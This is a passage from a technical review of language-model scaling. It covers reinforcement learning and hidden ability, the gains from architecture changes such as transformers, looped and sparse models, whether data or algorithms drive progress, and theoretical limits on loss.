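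Giving a model repeated attempts is another way to look for hidden ability. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when k was large. This can happen when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 10% and the trained model 50%. With 64 attempts, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still averages 50% because it can no longer solve one of them.

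In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the improvement from reinforcement learning could be traced to individual tokens. The training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced only 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain. Making the untrained model begin each answer with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

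The base model could therefore write nearly all of a successful solution. It mostly lacked the ability to identify which words to change and when. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model choose its own most probable token at the same points, the score rose only to 14.7%. Another method, which concentrated the base model's probabilities on its likelier answers, gave no consistent gain on these problems. Training had improved the model's decisions at a small number of points, and neither of these simpler methods could reproduce that improvement.

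### Longer training and harder problems

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On many tasks, the trained model still outperformed the original when both were given many attempts. It also solved some kinds of puzzle on which the original had failed every time. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. In areas where it already did well, training mostly made it more consistent.

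*ProRL* is evidence that reinforcement learning can build abilities, at least by combining simpler skills into procedures that the model would almost never have produced by chance. It is much weaker evidence that small exercises can do this, because Liu and colleagues needed a large and varied collection of problems.

Counting successes over many attempts can also exaggerate what a base model knows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of

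1 − (999/1000)^256 ≈ 23%

A base model may also reach the correct numerical answer through faulty reasoning. This luck matters less in programming tasks with thorough tests, and hardly at all when a computer checks every step of a proof. Evidence that a base model "already knew" a solution is therefore stronger when the answer is long and hard to guess.

There may be no sharp line between building an ability and eliciting it. If a model would succeed once in a billion attempts, the ability is present in theory but useless in practice. Training that makes success routine saves about a billion attempts, and most users would reasonably call that a new ability. Forecasters mainly need to know how many skills a developer can unlock this way before the model needs new information.

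Companies still buy training material skill by skill, which suggests that small exercises fail to teach many skills. The one-problem experiments mostly used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, which featured heavily in their pretraining and has answers that are easy to check. Bankers' spreadsheets and securities filings follow conventions that may rarely appear in public text, and a model can't learn them by repeatedly attempting a wind problem. A few companies' purchases can't settle the question, but they are consistent with the view that habits of reasoning transfer widely and specialised knowledge does not.

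### What a clean test would need

When an exercise comes before pretraining, the comparison model must get the same total compute as the model that does the exercise, including the compute spent on the exercise. Its starting values, learning rate and number of passes need just as much tuning. Each model size needs several random seeds, because Riazhskykh and colleagues often saw the result change direction. The test should cover both plentiful text and text that the model has already read a dozen times, because an exercise may help in only one of these cases.

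For pretrained models, the training data should be open to inspection, and the test questions should be newer than the data. Researchers should first measure how well the model does with the best prompt they can write, with training that rewards only the format, and, as a further control, with random rewards. They should then repeat the experiment with unrelated families of models, and use tasks whose answers are too long to guess. A gain that remains after these checks, even when the base model gets thousands of attempts, would be good evidence of a new ability.

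The test should also show whether an exercise can replace expert work. Researchers could pick a skill for which the model needs, say, 1,000 expert-written tasks to reach 90% accuracy, and train a second copy on an unrelated exercise first. If that copy then needs only 700 tasks, the exercise has replaced 300. Companies already pay for such tasks, so the net saving is the price of those 300 minus the cost of the exercise. Repeating the measurement in law, medicine, programming and office work would show how general the benefit is.

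## How much a change of architecture improves scaling

A new architecture changes the network itself, while training exercises change what the network has learned before it is trained on ordinary text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that developers have modified many times since. The value of a modification depends on whether its benefit stays the same or grows as training runs get larger.

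### A constant gain and a better exponent

If a developer always divides compute between model size and data in the best way, the Chinchilla law reduces to a formula with compute alone:

L = E + K/C^γ

The scaling exponent for compute, γ, equals αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.18 with the refitted constants. A better architecture can lower K, raise γ, or both. Researchers express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the old design's compute divided by the new design's compute at the same loss.

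Suppose the old design has the constants K₁ and γ₁, the new one has K₂ and γ₂, and E is the same for both. They reach the same loss when K₁/C₁^γ₁ = K₂/C₂^γ₂, so the gain is

C₁/C₂ = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₂) × C₁^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, the gain rises with compute. The table compares two hypothetical designs with an old one whose exponent is 0.08. The first has the same exponent and a threefold gain. The second has an exponent of 0.10 but no advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

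| Compute used by the old design | Gain with the same exponent | Gain with the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3× | 1× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3× | 2.5× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 3× | 10× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3× | 100× |

A researcher who tested both designs only at 10¹⁷ FLOP would choose the wrong one for a large training run. Finding a design with a better scaling exponent therefore takes experiments across several orders of magnitude of compute, which few research groups can afford.

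An architecture that reduces the compute needed for training reduces the text needed by a smaller factor. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text required grows with the square root of compute, so a design that needs a third of the compute uses a smaller model and reduces the text required by a factor of about 1.7.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, for a total gain of 22,000×. By its estimate, the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of this progress, and the Chinchilla scaling laws were equivalent to 8 to 16 months. Two years of progress at that rate is a gain of only 8×, so most of the total would have to come from many other ideas.

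Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those other ideas by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much efficiency the models lost. The innovations they tested explained less than 10× of the gain. Published estimates for changes they did not test, such as sparse models, tokenizers and better datasets, added less than another 10×.

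They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, while a transformer has direct access to every earlier token in its context. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million on the same web text. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

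The transformer's gain was 7.9× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29× at 10¹⁷. Extrapolated to the compute of the original transformer, it was about 77×. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, gave 6×, 28× and 91×. With the fitted exponents in the formula above, the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Most later changes to the transformer had no such effect. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components with versions closer to the 2017 design, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. The improvements also overlapped, according to Forethought. Multiplying their separate effects would give a 3.5× improvement, but together they gave only 1.3×.

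The other change whose value grew with scale was the rebalancing of model size and data after Chinchilla. Kaplan's rule makes models too large for their data, and the error grows with the compute budget. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues used as the 2023 scale, the rule gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train about 10 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Using the original Chinchilla constants, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that correcting the balance gained little at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7× at the 2023 scale. The gain at the 2023 scale falls to about 2.4× with the refitted constants.

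At that scale, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers is 352×. Multiplying it by 3.7× for rebalancing and 2.6× for everything else gives a total of about 3,360×. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues had given a total of 6,930× in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper. Their lower figure of 3,360× is smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5.

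The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The total could be too high, because researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale more steeply. It could also be too low, because the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's group had traced much of the transformer's advantage to its use of longer contexts. The evidence for a better exponent is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

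If this account is right, much of the measured progress came from running one good idea at a larger scale. Forethought illustrates this with the paper's earlier figures, in which the gain over an LSTM reaches 21,400× by 2025 as compute grows. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155×. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues assume that sparse transformers are always twice as efficient as dense ones. The efficiency of ever-larger sparse transformers then appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a dense transformer.

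### Better data as an explanation

Better training data could also account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having a nearly identical architecture and training setup. Qwen3's training dataset was larger and had much more mathematics, code and benchmark-style questions than Llama 2's, which was mostly ordinary web pages.

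Epoch AI finds this explanation plausible because architectures have changed so little. Its best guess is that software progress of all kinds, including training after pretraining, reduces the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so progress at that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, but their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Epoch concludes that better data and scale-dependent architectures both contributed, but is not sure that together they account for the whole gain.

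In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes similarly estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than 10×. As a check, he considers nanochat, the small model used as a baseline in the Slowrun contest, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests splitting this reduction into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient code and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them because they seemed plausible and did not measure them separately.

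Millidge had proposed a direct test, training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven training recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier selected as useful.

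Losses on different datasets can't be compared, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency 12.0× and the newest recipe 3.7×. If the gains multiplied, the newest recipe and data together would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest. The measured joint improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, not much more than the gain from data alone.

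This experiment may overstate how much data matters for large models. A small model can't learn everything in a broad web collection, so it benefits from training on only the most useful pages. Patel and Han expect large models to gain less from strict filtering, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until training on everything worked best. They also point out that architectural work has often made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. An experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit.

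The findings of Gundlach and of Patel and Han conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed dataset, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so they left out the largest architectural change. They also used exam questions, which reward training on educational text. The 22,000× estimate, however, comes from loss, so better data is a less obvious explanation for the missing factor of 6.5 than for gains on exams.

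Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by repeating the Patel and Han experiment at 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, including an LSTM, and measuring both exam scores and loss on a shared set of unseen text. A gap between old and new architectures that widened with compute while the data stayed fixed would show that the newer ones have a better exponent. If changing the data under a fixed architecture still brought the larger gain, that would favour the data explanation. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, and a compute-optimal run at 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion, so the old data would have to come from a larger collection or the model would make twenty passes over it.

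### Looped models

Some newer designs, called looped models, run each token through the same layers several times. The token usually passes through a few opening layers, then a middle block several times, then a few closing layers. Four passes through a block take as much compute as four separate blocks, but the model stores the weights of only one.

The largest looped models in these comparisons are the Ouro models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their layers, the two models matched ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. At four passes, they use about as much computation per token as ordinary models of 5.6 billion and 10.4 billion parameters, so looping saved memory but not computation.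 Comparisons with other developers' models also mix the effect of looping with differences in training data.

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) compared looped and ordinary models trained on the same data. Their looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on CORE, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, while an ordinary model with 1.3 billion scored 25.5. But the looped model runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it takes roughly twice as much compute to run as the larger model.

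Prairie and colleagues also asked how best to use extra compute when the number of parameters can't increase. The best number of loops grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.78. At the highest compute budgets, models that followed this rule scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher on CORE than models of the same size that used all the extra compute to train on more text. Looping is therefore useful for models that run on a phone or another device with little memory. The experiment did not include a larger model without loops trained with the same compute, so it doesn't show that looping is the best use of a compute budget.

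Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran that comparison. They trained 116 models, all of which applied 20 layers to each token. Some had 20 separate layers, while others applied a smaller block two, four or eight times. The team then replaced N in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. φ measures how much extra passes add, from 0 if they add nothing to 1 if each is worth as much as a new block. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes through a block were worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

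In this experiment, looped models had higher losses than ordinary models at equal compute, by 0.05 to 0.08 for models with four loops. The gap showed no sign of closing with scale: it was 0.061 in a test with about twenty times the compute of the largest run in the main experiment. Richer connections between passes raised φ to 0.65, and some two-loop models then matched or beat the ordinary ones. The fitted penalty for looping therefore depends on the design.

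Researchers at Q Labs, which runs the Slowrun contest, and New York University got a better scaling exponent by adding passes during training. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), they start with a shallow model and make it deeper partway through. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so extra layers may do little at the start. Adding them later can produce a deeper final model for the same total compute.

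The team fitted a separate scaling law to each design, using that design's best settings. The table gives each design's gain over an ordinary transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Change to the transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescale the signal between blocks and add back the output of the opening layers | 1.25× |
| Also add passes through the same block during training | 1.36× |
| Also add new blocks with their own parameters instead | 1.55× |

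All three gains grew with scale. Chen and colleagues then trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss matched the prediction, and an ordinary modern transformer would have needed 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss. They project a gain of 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. The growing model also matched a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters on CORE using about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that difference must come from other improvements since 2020, because the growing architecture accounts for only a factor of 1.8.

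This is good evidence for a slightly better exponent. Between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain rises by about 10 to 15% with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubled. The improvement came from adding depth during training and from better connections between blocks. Sharing parameters between passes was not enough alone.

Looping may help more when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. Increasing the number of loops reduced overfitting, and the best number of loops rose with compute. Looped models needed 2.2 times less compute to reach the best loss of an ordinary transformer with well-tuned weight decay. Extra loops let a model do more computation on each token without adding parameters that could memorise the text. This result comes from a single small dataset, so it is unclear how much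 text a large developer could save by looping.

Loss may also understate what looped models can do. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which looped models approached or beat deeper ordinary models on reasoning tasks, although they predicted text less well for the same compute. Ordinary models were better at recalling facts. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, but their models may have been too small to show one.

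### Sparse models and alternatives to attention

Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more memory, the reverse of looped models. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant 2×, based on published estimates. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree widely about its size, since the larger figure is for the smaller scale. The growth suggests a better scaling exponent but does not establish its value. Mixture-of-experts models do not help a developer who has run out of text, since they usually use more of it for the same compute budget.

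Changes to attention mostly reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. The model also stores a record of every earlier token in memory. Byrnes describes a series of designs that shrink this record. A 2019 design made long contexts practical but reduced quality, and later ones, including one from DeepSeek, recovered most of the lost quality.

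Linear attention and state-space models go further by replacing the growing record with a summary of fixed size, somewhat like an LSTM's memory. Hybrid models combine such layers with ordinary attention. These designs save memory and computation on long texts, but a fixed summary has to leave out some details that a later token might need. Their benefit depends on text length as well as training compute, so neither a constant gain nor a better exponent fully describes it. Byrnes considers more efficient long contexts very important but could not quantify their value. The experiments by Gundlach and by Patel and Han would have missed most of this benefit because they used passages of 128 and 2,048 tokens.

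### Whether the dataset decides the result

James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 blog post that the dataset determines a model's behaviour. After training many generative models, Betker had concluded that different architectures end up behaving nearly the same if they are large enough and train for long enough on the same data. On this view, a better architecture only reduces the compute needed to reach that behaviour.

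Comparisons between similar transformers largely support this. Llama 2 and Qwen3 perform very differently despite having nearly the same design. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for models that accept both text and images. One used a separate network, already trained on images, to prepare pictures for the language model, while the other fed in pieces of the raw image directly. Their loss curves on text were almost identical, with exponents of 0.0979 and 0.0973. This is only weak support for convergence, because both designs used the same kind of language model and differed mainly in how they handled pictures.

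Their results on images differed more. At the highest budget in the main experiment, the design without the image network needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But its loss was falling faster, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That supports the idea that built-in knowledge matters less as training grows. If the curves continue after they cross, though, the simpler design will have the lower loss, and the two will not converge. The predicted crossing also required much more compute for describing photographs and reading text in images than for science questions and charts.

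The LSTM is the clearest case of an architecture that changes the result at any practical scale. With the same data, it falls further behind the transformer as compute increases, so a developer with a finite budget would end up with a much worse model. This doesn't disprove Betker's claim about unlimited training, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs. Under their formula, the two eventually reach the same loss, and the experiments show only how much more compute the LSTM would need.

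Kim and colleagues compared single models with ensembles and found that, when the dataset is small, different methods would reach different losses even with unlimited compute. The differences came from training methods, not architecture, but they show that a finite dataset alone does not determine the loss.

Two architectures can also learn different skills from the same text. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of factual knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts to answer multi-step questions.

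## The lowest loss that data and compute allow

A new architecture can lower the loss only down to some limit, and people who expect architectures to saturate may have any of three limits in mind. Evidence that models are close to one of them gives little information about the other two.

| Limit | Fixed quantities | What would still lower the loss of a model at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the text | The kind of text and the length of the context | Only a longer context |
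| Best prediction from a dataset | The dataset | More data |
| Best prediction from a dataset within a compute budget | The dataset and the compute | More data or more compute |

The entropy is the lowest of the three limits, and each added restriction can raise the limit but never lower it. Strictly, a model is saturated when it reaches the limit for its dataset and compute budget, because no other architecture could do better without more data or compute.

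### The entropy of text

Suppose that after some context the next token is y with true probability p(y), and a model gives it probability q(y). The model's expected loss splits into two sums over all possible tokens:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The sum that contains only p is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The sum with the ratio p/q is the divergence between the true and predicted distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are right. If "heads" and "tails" are equally likely after "The coin came up", the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that assigns heads a probability of 0.8 and tails 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.92, of which 0.22 is divergence.

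*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets the constant in a fitted scaling law as an estimate of the source's entropy, and the part that shrinks with scale as an estimate of the divergence between the source and the model. This assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the source exactly. Models with a billion parameters came close to the estimated entropy for images of only 8 by 8 pixels, but even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

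Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. When they could see the previous 100 letters, he put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he thought it stopped falling at about that length of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a continuing decline, with the entropy per letter inversely proportional to the square root of the context length and therefore approaching zero.

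Language models can do the same guessing task with much longer passages. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as the context grew. At 100 characters, the loss was within Shannon's bounds. On web pages, it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Hilberg's curve. On poems, it seemed to level off.

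The most recent estimate comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for educational web text with at most 512 bytes of context. A byte is about one English letter. The best model tested under the same conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. At four bytes per token, the gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the floor is about 0.12 nats per token, or 7% of the model's loss.

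The floor of 0.593 is an extrapolation from the losses of released models, since nobody can observe the true probabilities. Such extrapolations are imprecise because a low floor with slow progress looks much like a high floor with fast progress over the measured range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving the floor out of a fit to one family of models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. When they refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the Chinchilla formula uses a single value for all sizes.

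In a second estimate, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a common loss floor to 28 groups of models, using web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. The best fit was 0.458 bits per byte, but values from 0.375 to 0.508 were also acceptable. They discarded values above 0.481 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss on these pages. Within the remaining range, the model's loss could already be at the floor or could still fall by more than a fifth.

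The floor also depends on the length of the context. Extra context can't make the next token less predictable on average, and it often helps, because a name or a definition from the first page recurs on the tenth. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline in loss over long distances to uncertainty about the rules a given text follows, which shrinks as the predictor processes more of the text. The estimate of 0.593 is for 512 bytes of context, so a model with more context could go below it without contradicting it. The value of 0.458 comes from longer contexts, but also from different pages, so the difference between the two floors doesn't measure the effect of context alone.

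Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because language has no true generating program. In practice, the term refers to the best prediction anyone could make for a specified kind of text and context. This is a useful target for engineers, but its value depends on the text and context chosen.

### The best prediction from a fixed dataset

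Many different sources could have produced the same finite dataset. An ideal Bayesian learner starts by giving each possible source a weight, and these starting weights are its prior. It then lowers the weights of sources that predicted the data badly and takes a weighted average of all the sources' predictions.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every source a computer could simulate. Each program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so short programs count most. Suppose that only two programs produce output that starts with 0101010101. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only ones. The 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of the 20-bit program, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

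This method has a strong guarantee. If a program of K bits describes the true source, that program has a weight of at least 2^−K in the average. The method therefore gives the whole dataset at least 2^−K times its true probability, and the total extra loss, however long the data, is at most

K × ln 2

If a one-gigabyte program could describe the source of human text, the extra loss would average less than 0.0002 per token over DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens. If the program took a terabyte, the guarantee would allow an average of up to 0.17, which is about the whole reducible loss of a Chinchilla-sized model. Nobody knows which size is closer to the truth, so the theory can't show how far today's models are from the limit for their data.

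The limit also depends on the programming language. As Finzi and colleagues note, switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference stops mattering with unlimited data, but it can determine the answer when the dataset is small. In a language where the repeating program took 15 bits and the odd one took 5, the same ten digits would make 1 by far the most likely prediction.

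No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full. It requires knowing which programs will reproduce the data, and some programs run for a very long time before they print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will finish. For related reasons, no general procedure can find the shortest description of a dataset, so nobody can routinely confirm that a model has extracted everything in its training data.

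No learner that runs on a computer can be best for every source. For any such learner, a programmer can write a source that runs a copy of it and always prints the digit to which the learner assigns the lower probability. The learner's loss is then at least 0.69 on every digit. A second learner built around the source's rule would have a loss of zero, because the sequence is completely determined. Averaged over all possible sequences, every method of guessing the next digit is right exactly half the time. Results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, mean that a learner can do well on some sources only by doing worse on others.

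Human text is very different from such a hostile source, so some priors suit it far better than others. A model's architecture, starting values and training recipe together act as its prior. Two designs can therefore have different lowest losses on the same dataset even with unlimited compute, so "the limit of the data" makes sense only for a stated prior.

### What limited compute adds

Limiting running time makes Solomonoff's method computable, but it is still far too slow to use. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and running a single operation for each would take over a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Practical training has to find a good predictor without checking every alternative, so the result may be much worse than the best one.

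Limited compute also makes some text less predictable. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks random to any efficient observer who lacks the starting key. A predictor that knows the generator and has unlimited computing power can soon predict the output fully, but every practical predictor has a loss close to 0.69 per binary digit. Finzi and colleagues call the content that a limited observer can't predict "time-bounded entropy". It is never lower than the ordinary entropy.

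When compute is limited, the loss also depends on the order of the text. A page that gives two large primes and then their product is easy to complete, because multiplication is quick. If the product comes first, the predictor has to factor it, which takes far more computation. A predictor with unlimited compute would have the same total loss on both pages, because they contain the same information. An architecture that can do more computation per token may therefore reach a lower loss on text like this, even with the same training data.

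### Predicting the scaling exponent from language

Nobody can calculate the lowest loss that data and compute allow, so several groups have tried to explain how fast models approach it. If the scaling exponent for data depends only on the text, a better architecture's advantage can't grow with scale.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measured properties of a text collection. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. If Hₙ is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, they assume that

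Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−γ

The other is how quickly the link between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. The team counted how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart and subtracted the frequency expected by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table, c(n), falls roughly as

c(n) ∝ n^−β

In a sample of P tokens, random noise in these counts is about 1/√P. A model can use a link over distance n only if the link is stronger than the noise. Setting n^−β equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest context the model can exploit:

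n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. What remains of its reducible loss is then the part it could remove only by looking further back:

L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent is γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

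| Text collection | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

With an exponent of 0.185, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by 12%, and halving that loss takes about 42 times as much text. Ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long.

The team then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on growing samples, and the loss fell at about the predicted rate. They also tested the mechanism more directly by plotting a separate learning curve for each context length. When rescaled with the measured γ and β, the curves fell onto a single line, which is hard to explain unless more data mainly helps by extending the context a model can use. However, the LLaMA-style model's curves lined up better with a lower β than the one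 measured, though its overall exponent still agreed with the prediction.

The test covers a narrow range. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The two predicted exponents also differ by just over 1.5 times their combined error, so the experiment is only weak evidence that different text produces different exponents.

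In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) object that Cagnetta's data analysis ignores the irreducible loss. Barkeshli's experiments suggest that ignoring it can make exponents look less than half their true size. This may partly explain why the predicted exponents are so far below the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law.

In this theory, other architectures should have the same exponent, and differ only in the constant in front, if they quickly learn to use the context within reach. The constant still matters, because with an exponent of 0.185, a design that lowers the reducible loss by a tenth at every scale needs only 57% as much text to reach the same loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and simple counting methods to fail this condition and scale worse. They leave open whether state-space models and convolutional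 networks (which apply the same small filter at every position) meet it.

They also don't claim that transformers have the best possible exponent. In earlier experiments on artificial data with a nested structure, convolutional networks needed less data than transformers because they automatically apply what they learn at one position to others. This may not help with natural language, but the result rules out a general argument that no architecture can find structure before the pairwise correlations rise above the noise.

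### Other explanations of the exponent

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, start from rare facts and patterns instead of long contexts. They assume that the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to k^−a, where a is greater than 1. A dataset of D examples then covers roughly the D^(1/a) most common patterns. The patterns it misses have a total frequency, and so contribute a loss, proportional to

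D^(−(a − 1)/a)

If a is 1.5, the exponent is one third. If a learner must see a pattern m times instead of once, the exponent stays the same, but the effect is equivalent to dividing the data by m. Under these assumptions, a better architecture could reduce m to 1 but could gain nothing more from the same text.

That would be a true limit of the data if every pattern were independent of the others, as Zou and colleagues assume. Names and birthdays are nearly independent, but many other patterns are not. For example, a learner that has understood multiplication can work out products that never appear in its training text. The limit is therefore most convincing for arbitrary facts and least convincing for skills.

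Liu and colleagues trace the exponent to the architecture instead. Attention uses a function called softmax to turn a set of scores into weights that add up to 1. To concentrate on one earlier token, it needs large differences between the scores. Call their typical size b. In the team's simplified models the loss is proportional to 1/b once b is large, and training increases b at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/b². So b³ grows in proportion to training time t, and

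b ∝ t^(1/3), L − E ∝ t^(−1/3)

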